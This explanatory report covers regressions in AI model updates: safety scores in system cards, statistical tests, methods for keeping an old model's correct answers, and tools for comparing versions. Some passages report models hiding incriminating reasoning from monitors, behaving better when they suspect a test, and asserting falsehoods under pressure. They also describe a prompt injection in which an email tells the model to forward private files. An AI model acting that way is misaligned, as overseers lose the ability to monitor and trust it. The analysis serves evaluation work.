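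The new model made significantly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant, especially on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and scored 5.5 points higher on a test of how well models help clinicians. OpenAI's policy on gore covers only gratuitously graphic content. Help with violence falls under another category, on which the new model did slightly better. A company could reasonably accept more gore in return for fewer medical errors, but OpenAI did not make that argument in the card.

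### Why "not significant" does not mean "no worse"

In OpenAI's table, the 5.1-point fall in the score for sexual content was statistically significant, but the larger 7.7-point fall in the score for hate was not. This can happen because statistical significance depends on more than the size of a fall.

OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which looks only at the cases where the two models differ. If neither model is better, each difference is equally likely to be a fix (only the new model passes) or a break (only the old model passes). Ten breaks and two fixes would have a p-value of about 4%, below the usual 5% cutoff, while nine breaks and three fixes would have one of about 15%. A small set of prompts produces few differences, so even a large fall in the score may not be statistically significant.

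The extremism score shows how insensitive a significance test can be. GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures, so the new model could only add them. Five new failures and no fixes give a p-value of 6.25%, so at least six were needed for a significant result. The published scores are consistent with a set of only 53 prompts, with one failure for GPT-5.2 Instant and three for GPT-5.5 Instant. On a set of that size, a model could go from no failures to failing 9% of prompts without the change being significant.

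Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose the old model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in every 1,000 requests of some kind, and the new one to 3 in 1,000. If a team tries 1,000 prompts once with each model, it should expect one failure from the old model and three from the new one. The McNemar test would detect this regression only about 4% of the time, so the team would probably describe the models as comparable. The team would need roughly 9,000 prompts to detect the regression 80% of the time. If users make a million such requests a day, the new model will give 2,000 more dangerous answers a day than the old one.

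A 5% cutoff limits how often a team raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a real regression, which is usually the more serious mistake in a safety test. To claim that the new model is no worse, a team has to show that any loss is smaller than a limit it chose beforehand, known as a non-inferiority margin. If the test set is too small to show this, the team doesn't know whether the loss is within the margin.

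Increases in failures that are not statistically significant can also add up over several releases. On sexual content involving minors, the failure rate rose from 7.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 9.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 15.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 19.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested only the last increase and found that it was not significant, but the final rate was two and a half times the first. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the older scores, which make the trend visible.

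A second source of evidence can help when the first is too weak. In simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance, failures rose from 0.5% with GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI found that this increase was not statistically significant either. It also saw no increase in bad answers in live experiments, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. The two results together are a stronger argument than the significance test alone, although live experiments can also be too weak to detect rare failures.

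### When the test is at fault

Sometimes a score falls because the grading is wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists scores of 0.943 for GPT-5.4 and 0.868 for GPT-5.5 in the hate category. Staff traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Translating such text does not break OpenAI's policies, so the grader had been counting acceptable answers as failures. If GPT-5.4 had refused more of these requests, GPT-5.5 may even have improved by refusing fewer acceptable requests.

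OpenAI left the original score in the table and explained it in a note, but a reader can't tell whether the translations account for the whole fall. Correcting the grading for both models and publishing the new scores too would have been more useful. The same table shows the extremism score falling from 1.000 to 0.925, with no explanation. OpenAI wrote only that regressions in most categories were not significant, and did not name the exceptions.

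Investigating only the bad results biases the evaluation in the new model's favor. Suppose grading errors make a new model look worse on five tests and better on five others. If staff check only the five losses, they will find the errors and dismiss those losses, but the five false gains will stay in the card. A team can avoid this by checking a few of the largest gains as carefully as the largest losses.

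Developers also tend to describe gains more precisely than losses. OpenAI named self-harm as one of two categories in which GPT-5.4 had improved significantly on GPT-5.2. That gain was 2.6 points, according to figures in the later GPT-5.5 card, and GPT-5.5 then lost 2.8 points. OpenAI did not specifically mention the loss. The two changes could differ in significance, which depends on how many individual answers changed in each direction, but readers cannot check this.

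Tests on typical ChatGPT conversations suggested that GPT-5.5 invented facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives, possibly more for one model than the other, and said it would investigate. The blogger thezvi replied in *GPT 5.5* that a developer without time to investigate a flaw in its test has to assume the worst. That is a sensible default for serious harms, because otherwise a developer could dismiss any unwelcome result as a test error without checking. For minor harms, it could delay a better model because of a measurement error.

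A safety score can fall because of both grading errors and a real regression. OpenAI attributed some of GPT-5.2's errors to the grader, but concluded that the rest appeared to be a regression on requests for help with illicit acts. It released the model anyway, disclosed the regression, and said it would investigate for future updates.

### From 99.8% to 96.3%

GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while it works. For example, an email might contain a line telling the model to forward the user's private files. OpenAI tested known attacks of this kind through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of them and GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%. This is one of the larger changes in the GPT-5.5 card, but OpenAI does not comment on it there.

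The 3.5-point fall from 99.8% matters because it raised the share of attacks that succeed from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteenfold. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have a 4% chance of at least one success against GPT-5.4 and a 53% chance against GPT-5.5.

The eighteenfold figure is uncertain because the old failure rate is so close to zero. If the 0.2% came from one failure in 500 attempts, the true rate could have been as high as 1.1%, and the increase closer to threefold. The test may also have overstated GPT-5.4's resistance to attacks. thezvi thought 99.8% was far too high for a realistic test, and also called OpenAI's analysis inadequate. OpenAI had acknowledged in GPT-5.2's card that its prompt-injection tests came from the same data it used for training, so they did not measure resistance to new attacks. If that was still true, GPT-5.4 may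 have learned those attacks unusually well, and the fall is weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5 would handle unfamiliar ones.

None of this shows that GPT-5.5 was as safe as its predecessor. A business whose software reads email from strangers had good reason to test the model with its own attacks before switching, or to require a person's approval before the model sent anything.

OpenAI later retired the connectors test because recent models scored too close to 100% for it to distinguish between them. On a newer test of hidden instructions, OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Failures fell by a factor of about 18. The similarity to the earlier figure is a coincidence. Because the tests differ, the gain does not directly show that OpenAI repaired the earlier loss.

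### Better behaviour that is harder to check

GPT-6 Astra also gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests. Its monitoring results were mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning to look for misconduct.

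A drop in flags can mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more, and the two are difficult to separate. Suppose the old model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90% of the cases, which gives 90 flags. The new model misbehaves 60 times, but the monitor catches only 75%, which gives 45 flags. The number of flags halves and the model does misbehave less, but undetected cases rise from 10 to 15.

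OpenAI released Astra because the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors. Without such instructions, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools. This helps, but it is a weaker safeguard than the filter on GPT-5.5 Instant because it depends on the ability that had got worse.

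Anthropic has also released models with mixed results. In its *System Card* (2026), it judged the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 to be "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Basing the argument on the level of risk rather than on whether it increased is sound as long as the limit on acceptable risk stays the same from one release to the next. Anthropic also acknowledged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

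Misconduct in Anthropic's tests fell with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, but the model more often said it suspected it was being tested. This makes the better score harder to interpret. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 20% of the time, its measured rate of misconduct will be 8%. If a new version suspects a test 80% of the time, the rate will fall to 2%, even though its behaviour with real users hasn't changed. Mythos 5.2 may behave better, but the lower rate alone isn't enough to establish how much.

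According to thezvi, the outside testers Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also showed awareness of being tested, doing so 22% of the time, compared with 12% to 17% for earlier GPT models. A developer can limit its comparison of misconduct to cases where neither model mentions being tested, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Developers can also make the tests more realistic. For its study of programming work, OpenAI built a simulator that imitates the responses of real tools. When it asked GPT-5.4 to tell the original records from the simulated ones, the model picked the original 52.5% of the time, little better than chance. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed, so a developer would need to repeat that check with each new release.

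## Research on updates that keep the old model's correct answers

Developers can also try to prevent regressions during training by teaching the new model to keep the old one's correct answers. The idea grew out of research on people who make decisions with a computer's advice. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ask whether a person and an AI system could perform worse together after the system becomes more accurate. They imagine a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95% but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting predictions she should now check.

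### An experiment with a fallible assistant

Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to play a game with an AI assistant named Marvin. Each worker judged whether each of 150 coloured shapes was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so nobody could learn to judge the shapes unaided. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every answer would break even on average. To earn money, a worker had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

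After 75 shapes, the researchers switched to a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. One group of workers got a compatible update, which failed only where the old version had, for example on small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, which also failed on shapes that the old version had judged correctly. The compatible update raised workers' earnings. Workers who got the incompatible update did worse than if Marvin had never changed, because they had to learn again when to trust it.

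The payments help explain this. A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per shape (80% of 4 cents). The better version can add at most 0.2 cents (5% of 4 cents). But a new error where the worker trusts Marvin turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16. If such errors occur on 1% of shapes, they cost the worker 0.2 cents per shape until the worker notices, which cancels the update's largest possible gain.

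Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty for errors to imitate high-stakes work, and a lower penalty would have reduced the damage. The game also ended 75 shapes after the update, while someone who uses an assistant for years has more time to benefit from an improved one. On the other hand, workers found out immediately whether each answer was right. A doctor may find out weeks later or never, so the harm from new errors could last much longer.

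Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. It equals 100% minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu calculate it, so it is 93.75% in the earlier example of 1,000 cases. Bansal and colleagues also defined a score for an individual user, which counts only the correct answers that the user trusted. A new error does little harm to someone who always checked that kind of answer. A developer with millions of users can't know what each of them trusts, so in practice it has to count every case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong.

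The team then trained pairs of ordinary classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the old model and 5,000 for the new one. The new model was better every time but kept only 40% to 76% of the old one's correct answers. The Mistral update described earlier kept only 45% of the old version's correct answers to competition mathematics problems, although most updates change the training data much less than these experiments did and so might be expected to keep more.

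Later researchers applied this way of counting to language models. The studies below measure how many stored cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They don't repeat the experiment with people to test whether those errors make anyone work less well, so the evidence that new errors can outweigh better accuracy for a team still comes mainly from a game about coloured shapes.

### Why extra weight on old successes was not enough

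Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the loss, equal to the new model's loss on the cases the old model got right, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses. With simple classifiers, the new model could keep somewhat more of the old model's correct answers with little drop in accuracy, but keeping a very high share of them reduced accuracy.

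Yan and colleagues tried the same formula on image-recognition networks as a baseline for their own method, but it worked poorly. When they trained one network twice on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the penalty reduced negative flips only from 6.4% to 5.7% of all images. On a collection of plant and animal photographs, flips rose from 7.8% to 11.1% and the network became less accurate. They couldn't find a weight that preserved the old model's correct answers without making the network memorise its training images. The penalty also gives the new network very little information, since it marks an image as important but doesn't show how the old model recognised it.

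### Imitating the old model where it was right

Distillation passes on more. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the full set of scores that another gives to the possible answers. A photograph of a cat might get a high score for "cat", a fairly high one for "fox" and a low one for "lorry", and the new model learns to reproduce all three. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, puts more weight on imitation where the old model was right. For each training case, the loss is

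loss = *L* + λ × (α + β*r*) × *D*

- *L* is the ordinary loss, which rewards getting the right answer.
- *D* is half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' scores.
- *r* is 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 if it didn't.
- α is the weight on imitating the old model everywhere, and β is the extra weight where it was right. Yan and colleagues mainly used 1 and 5.
- λ sets how much imitation matters compared with accuracy. They used 1.

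Suppose the old model scores a picture 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the new model scores it 3 and 4. *D* is then ½ × (2² + 2²) = 4. If the picture shows a cat, the old model was right, and the penalty is 6 × 4 = 24, which pushes the new model strongly towards the old scores. If it shows a dog, the old model was wrong, and the penalty is only 4, so the ordinary loss can more easily keep the new model's correct answer.

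Imitating the old model only where it was right (α at 0, β at 1) only reduced flips to 5.3%, while ordinary distillation, which imitates it on all cases (α at 1, β at 0), reduced them to 3.9%. Imitating it on all cases with extra weight on those it got right (α at 1, β at 5) reduced them to 2.4%. Yan and colleagues concluded that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the cases, including those the old model got wrong. Too much extra weight increased flips, which rose to 6.9% with β at 20.

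In that test, the new network was no better than the old one to begin with, so there was little improvement to lose. Yan and colleagues also replaced a small network (ResNet-18) with a larger and better one (ResNet-50). Per 1,000 images, the ordinary upgrade broke 49 and fixed 93, while the upgrade with focal distillation broke 29 and fixed 66. The method prevented 20 breaks but gave up 27 fixes. That trade-off is good only if a break does at least a third more harm than a missed fix.

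Focal distillation sacrifices more accuracy when the old model is much worse. In another test, where the old network was smaller and was trained on only half the data, the method reduced flips from 3.6% to 2.4% but lost about a third of the accuracy gain.

### Setting a limit on breaks

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, described the problem as making the new model as accurate as possible while keeping its negative flip rate below a chosen limit. Developers can't train a model on this goal directly. Training works by making many tiny adjustments and checking whether each one helps, but a tiny adjustment usually changes no answers, so the negative flip rate doesn't show which adjustments to make. Xie and colleagues replaced the limit with a penalty on the difference between the two models' probabilities, and applied it only to training cases that the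 old model got right and the new model was currently getting wrong. The result is again a form of distillation, and it no longer guarantees that the model stays within the limit.

One study tested distillation on BERT, an early language model from Google, using seven sets of language questions. When BERT-large replaced the smaller BERT-base, distillation reduced the average flip rate (the share of cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong) from 4.6% to 2.9%, and accuracy rose by more than a percentage point. But the average makes distillation look more dependable than it was, because nearly 90% of the reduction came from the two smallest test sets, which had roughly 300 and 400 cases. On the three sets with the most training data, the number of flips fell by only 4% to 13%.

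Xie and colleagues also tested an ensemble, in which several copies of the new model, trained with different random numbers, vote on each answer. This can prevent flips without using the old model, because each copy makes some errors by chance and the others outvote it. With five copies of BERT-base, flips fell by 56%, and by about half on the large test sets. With BERT-large they fell by only 21%, perhaps because a different kind of model also makes systematic new errors, which every copy shares. Yan and colleagues got even better results with ensembles of 16 image networks but considered them too expensive to run at scale.

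A team can enforce a limit more directly if it changes less of the model. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, aimed to make a small open model choose "none of the above" when a multiple-choice question about an image has no valid answer. An existing training method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but the model lost 62 correct answers and gained 41.

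Zhang left the model unchanged and added a filter that can only replace an answer with "none of the above". He used separate questions to set the filter's threshold so that it would reject no more than a fixed share of correct answers. With a limit of 0.5%, the filter rejected 8 correct answers out of 5,626 in the final test and recognised 74% of the unanswerable questions, up from 55%. At its usual threshold, it recognised 92% but rejected 298 correct answers. A filter like this can't correct wrong answers to questions that do have an answer.

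### Blending old and new parameters

A language model's parameters are numbers, so a developer can average two models. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start with the old model, continue training it on the old and new data together, and then blend the result with the original:

blended parameter = α × old parameter + (1 − α) × new parameter

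If a parameter was 0.2 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one, and α is 0.3, the blended value is 0.48. A larger α prevents more breaks but eventually loses the new model's improvement. The developer can choose α after training by testing a few values, and can change it later if users complain. The blended model takes no more compute to run than either original.

On requests to a voice assistant, Schumann and colleagues reduced flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, from 3.3% to 1.4% while accuracy stayed at 83.4%. Because accuracy is the same, a new model that breaks 19 fewer cases in every 1,000 must also fix 19 fewer. A developer may still prefer this model because existing users keep more of what worked, but new users gain nothing from it.

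On banking questions, flips fell from 3.0% to 0.8%. Nearly two-thirds of that reduction came from continuing to train the old model instead of starting again, before any blending. The shared starting point also matters for blending. Schumann and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed midway between the old model and one trained separately, so a developer can't expect to fix a separately trained model by mixing in some of the old one. Blending also failed to reduce flips in one test where the update added a new category of news article.

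### MUSCLE and the adapter method

Echterhoff and colleagues designed MUSCLE for companies that take an open model and specialise it with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained for one task. When the open model's developer releases a new version, the company has to train a new adapter, and some answers break. MUSCLE adds another round of training:

1. The company trains an ordinary adapter for the new model.
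2. It makes a copy of that adapter and continues to train the copy on the same task.
3. For each word or part of a word, it checks whether the copy currently predicts the right one.
4. If the prediction is right, training keeps the copy close to the ordinary new model. If it is wrong, training pulls the copy towards the old model.

When Meta's Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, MUSCLE reduced flips by 41% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible next sentence. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, so this time the new model broke fewer cases and fixed more. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from the two models. But their method also includes extra training, and the alternatives they compared all used the old model too, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the old model.

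Higher accuracy alone should reduce flips. Before MUSCLE, flips were 52% of the number expected if the old and new models' errors were independent, and after it they were 41%. If that ratio had stayed at 52%, the higher accuracy would have reduced flips from 10.3% to about 7.8%, which is 60% of the total reduction. Only the remaining 40% is evidence that the new model's errors became more like the old one's.

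Echterhoff and colleagues also value consistency when both models are wrong, because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake, whereas Yan and colleagues wanted to copy the old model only when it was right. Familiar mistakes are easier to live with in a tool people use every day, but preserving them may also preserve biases, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues mention but did not study.

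This table gives one result for each method, with flips as a share of all cases. The arrows lead from the ordinary update to the treated one:

| Method | Update | Negative flips | Accuracy of new model | Models to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.9% → 2.9% | 74.2% → 73.5% | 1 |
| Ensemble (old and new) | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.9% → 1.6% | 74.2% → 77.8% | 16 |
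| Distillation | BERT-base to BERT-large | 4.6% → 2.9% | 86.1% → 87.3% | 1 |
| Ensemble | BERT-base to BERT-large | 4.6% → 3.6% | 86.1% → 86.7% | 5 |
| Weight interpolation | More banking data | 3.0% → 0.8% | 86.2% → 85.5% | 1 |
| MUSCLE | Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% | 1 |

The tasks and models differ too much to rank the methods from this table. No method in the table removed all the breaks, even on narrow tasks with small models.

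### More breaks when the models are close

Echterhoff and colleagues found more negative flips when the old and new models had similar accuracy. A negative flip is a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Much of the finding follows from arithmetic. Suppose that on 14% of cases, one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models are equally accurate, the new one fixes 7% of cases and breaks 7%. If it is 4 points more accurate, it fixes 9% and breaks 5%, and if it is 10 points more accurate, it fixes 12% and breaks 2%.

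The pattern is clear in their results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when flips are a share of all the problems. It partly disappears when they are a share of the problems that the old model got right:

| Update | Gain in accuracy (points) | Broken, of all problems | Broken, of those the old model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | +3.2 | 11.6% | 43% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | +8.6 | 8.5% | 35% |
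| Phi 1.5 to 2 | +18.2 | 5.9% | 20% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | +26.6 | 2.0% | 59% |

Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems, and its successor failed more than half of those. The flip rate was still low because Phi 1 had few correct answers to lose, so a low flip rate after a big improvement can simply mean that the old model was bad. Few people would want to preserve Phi 1's answers, and using MUSCLE to do so lowered accuracy by three points and hardly changed the number of flips.

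MUSCLE worked best when the two models were about equally accurate, which is encouraging for companies that often release small updates. Those updates are also the hardest to justify shipping, because they fix only slightly more answers than they break.

### Predicting which answers will break

If training can't stop a new model from failing on requests the old one handled correctly, a team might still detect those requests while the model is in use and send them to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested how well this could work with six pairs of open models on six tests, two each of multiple-choice knowledge, mathematics and programming. They analysed one pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger than the old one.

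Sheng and Lu looked for measurable signs that an update had probably turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The simplest is the new model's confidence, which is the probability it gives its own answer. Other signs compare the two models. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much more probability the new model gives an answer than the old model does. If the new model writes a program that the old model would have been very unlikely to write, the update has probably changed how the model handles that problem. Sheng and Lu also compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the 50 most likely next words or parts of words at each step, and the internal numbers the models compute as they process text.

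Each signal's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than an unbroken one. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect signal 100%. On MMLU-Pro multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence scored 82% to 85%. On competition mathematics it scored only 57% to 68%, and likelihood drift improved the prediction in three of the five main model pairs. Signals that compare the models helped most often with programming, where a model can confidently write code that fails. Combining several signals rarely predicted better than the best single signal.

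Sheng and Lu also tested whether the broken answers were ones the old model had been unsure about. This was largely true of the MMLU-Pro questions, but in programming the old model's confidence sometimes predicted which answers would break no better than chance. A team therefore can't assume that an update will keep the correct answers the old model was most confident in.

Even the good results depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly, and teams seldom know this for live requests. Without that knowledge, the figure for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 59% and 63%. Low confidence also flags questions that both models get wrong, and sending those back to the old model doesn't produce a correct answer.

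### What it costs to fall back on the old model

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model. They reported three examples, using signals that compare the two models. The net change in accuracy makes it possible to work out how many of the new model's fixes each trial lost:

| Update and test | Breaks repaired | Fixes lost | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
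| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 12 of 45 | About 16 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval programs | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 |

The best result is a net gain of three programs out of 164. Even that makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing which ones worked. They present the trial as a proof of concept. A team would have to choose its signal on one set of cases and test it on another. In the mathematics example, using confidence alone repaired 18 of the 45 breaks, more than using the comparison signal did.

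Falling back to the old model is hard because the questions the new model gets newly wrong look like the ones it gets newly right. In the earlier example with 50 breaks and 90 fixes, sending a random tenth of the cases to the old model would repair 5 breaks and undo 9 fixes. A signal for choosing which cases to send helps only if it selects more breaks than fixes. That is harder when the new model is a bigger improvement, so fallback works least well for the updates a team most wants to ship.

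Returning to the old model for everything can lose even more correct answers than upgrading did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a search result is relevant. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8% of the new model's. By those figures, the upgrade fixed nearly four judgments for each one it broke.

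Keeping two models running also takes more computing resources. If a team uses only the new model's confidence, the old model answers only the selected 10% of requests, but it must still be ready at all times. Signals that compare the models require the old one to process every request, either to write its own answer or to score the new model's answer, which can nearly double the computation. Users may also wait longer while the system decides.

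In a method from Cai and colleagues, the new model produces several candidate answers to every request, and the old model picks the one to which it assigns the highest probability. In their tests on sentence structure and voice commands, this kept more of the old model's correct answers than distillation or ensembles did, and it also improved accuracy. Running both models may be worthwhile when the old one is small and losing correct answers would cause serious problems. But the method can't recover a correct answer that isn't among the new model's candidates.

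Falling back to the old model makes more sense when a team already knows which kind of request the new model handles worse. If a company finds most of the new errors in one type of insurance claim, it can use a simple rule to send those claims to the old model and everything else to the new one. This works only while the vendor keeps the old model available.

### How far this applies to frontier models

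None of these methods has been shown to work on a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. BERT-large has 340 million parameters, the largest language models in the MUSCLE tests had about 7 billion, and Sheng and Lu's had at most 9 billion. Sheng and Lu also switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning and took one answer per question, so the breaks they counted include some borderline cases that repeated attempts might have resolved.

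The problem does carry over. Xu and Wu found reliable regressions in every upgrade they tested between recent OpenAI models, most of which were close in accuracy. The remedies are less certain to carry over, because they mostly rely on knowing the right answer to each training case. A developer can check a sum or a multiple-choice question automatically, but ordinary conversation has many good answers. Echterhoff and colleagues ran into this when they scored summaries of conversations by how many words each shared with a human-written summary. By that measure, 49% of the summaries got worse when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, although the average score rose slightly. Many of those summaries may only have been worded differently.

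Imitation also preserves whatever old behaviour scored well on the chosen measure. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep the GPT-4o answers that users rated highly, GPT-5 would probably have kept some of the flattery too. A developer needs to decide which old behaviour is worth keeping before it trains a new model to keep it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the parameters of their own models, so they could use any of these methods, though blending would require the new model to start from the old one. Their customers mostly can't, because distillation requires the old model's scores for the possible answers and blending requires its parameters. MUSCLE requires both models to divide text into the same pieces, so it couldn't be used even for the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

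Customers can still change the prompt and other components around the model. In the study of search results, one prompt wording led to far more regressions than another for nearly every model family, so a business could test several prompts before rejecting an upgrade. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies products that look up documents before answering, and tests whether keeping some results from the old search system reduces regressions when a new one replaces it. These changes don't require access to the model's parameters, but a business has to know which of its cases broke, and why, before it can choose one.

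## Inspecting the cases that got worse

Programmers look for broken cases in ordinary software with regression tests, which are stored checks that they run after every change. If a check that used to pass now fails, the change probably introduced a bug. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) gives three reasons why this practice does not transfer directly to a product built on a language model that a vendor can change or retire. Models often change individual answers after an update, so a single failed check does not point to a bug. A prompt that suits one version may not suit the next. Answers also vary between attempts, so a check can fail even though nothing has changed.

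Ma and colleagues asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label online comments and discussions as toxic or not. They tried four prompts and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of the answers went from right to wrong. At that rate, a team with 1,000 stored checks would see about 109 new failures after an update, too many to treat each one as a bug. In 63.8% of these regressions, the model gave the same label in all 20 repeated attempts, so most were not borderline cases.

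The effect of changing models depended heavily on the prompt. When the newest model replaced the one before it, accuracy on general online comments fell from 92.8% to 73.3% with a prompt that explained toxicity in detail, but rose from 77.4% to 82.0% with a prompt that included two examples. A team using the detailed prompt could have recovered 8.7 of the 19.5 points it lost by switching to the prompt with examples.

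Ma and colleagues recommend testing slices, groups of cases that share a feature, and counting a slice as worse only if its score falls by more than a set amount. Of the discussions they collected from the programming site GitHub, 42.5% were toxic, but toxic discussions made up 90% of the regressions. The updates had therefore mostly made the models miss toxic discussions, which a moderator would want to know. Their narrower slices are less convincing. Politics set off 25.7% of the toxic discussions and 33.3% of the toxic discussions that regressed. Ma and colleagues don't say how many regressed, and if there were few, the difference could easily be luck.

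### Two early tools

Many teams compare answers in a spreadsheet, which is awkward for long texts. Dixit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RETAIN*, describe a tool for people who are moving a prompt from one model to another. Its main screen has three panels:

- The first lists the scores. The user sets a tolerance, and can then hide every case whose two scores differ by less.
- The second has charts of the average, the spread of scores and the regressions, along with a table of the two models' answers side by side.
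- The third groups the differences. The user enters a goal, GPT-4 reads both sets of answers and describes each relevant difference in four or five words, and GPT-3.5 marks the answers that fit a description. The user can turn a description into an automatic check.

On artificial data with known differences, the tool marked only 38% of the answers that had the error, and 69% of the answers it marked had it. If 100 answers had the error, the tool would mark about 55 answers, 38 of them correctly, so it is accurate enough to find examples of an error but not to count how many answers have it.

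Dixit and colleagues also tested RETAIN with 12 engineers and researchers, recruited through an internal messaging service. In the first part, participants had 15 minutes per set to note planted errors. They noted 165 with RETAIN and 86 with Excel, but the average number of error types was only slightly higher with RETAIN (2.56, compared with 2.22 for Excel). The tool therefore mainly helped people find more errors of the same kinds.

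In the second part, participants had 15 minutes to adapt a GPT-3.5 prompt for a small Llama 3 model. Those with RETAIN made 4.55 edits on average, compared with 2.6 for those using an ordinary programming notebook. Their answers also scored higher for similarity to a reference text (0.704 against 0.625). The study had few participants, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

Google's tool, which Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Comparator*, is for open-ended answers that have no single correct version. A third model reads each pair of answers, rates which is better and gives its reasons, often several times per pair. One side of the screen is a table of prompts, answers, average ratings and summarised reasons. The other side has charts that help the user work out when, why and how the models differ:

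- For "when", the user sees how often each model wins in each category, such as coding or email.
- For "why", a model writes labels from a sample of the reasons, such as "is more concise", and the software matches every reason to the labels closest to it in meaning.
- For "how", the user sees phrases that one model uses much more than the other, and can search for patterns such as bulleted lists.

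More than 400 people at Google used the tool in its first three months, and Kahng and colleagues watched six of them. One hid the ratings and tried to predict them. Another read the cases where the new model had scored badly, because the model that gives the ratings is not always right. The tool can't replace either check, because any mistakes in the ratings also appear in its charts.

### Tools since 2025

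Later tools let people compare more than one answer per model. *NeMo-Inspector* (2025) lets a user read two models' answers side by side and compare repeated runs. *Beyond One Output* (2026) found that people who build with language models often judge them by reading many answers for common patterns and outliers, but can't read every answer. It proposes a visual summary of what the answers share and where they differ. In a test of *Lexara* (2026), a toolkit for comparing models that make charts, one participant said that seeing a faulty chart next to the correct one made the error obvious. The same participant rejected the model the tool recommended because another came out ahead in their own tally.

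Researchers have also looked for differences that nobody thought to test for. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar ones, and a model summarised each group in a sentence. The researchers then used 500 new prompts to measure how often each difference occurred and how reliably it pointed to the right model.

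Applied to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this method found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented. But when another team deliberately trained a small model to assume the user was a woman, the method missed it, because the assumption almost never showed in answers to these prompts. The method is better suited to finding common changes in style than rare faults, and someone still has to decide whether a change such as more tables is a regression.

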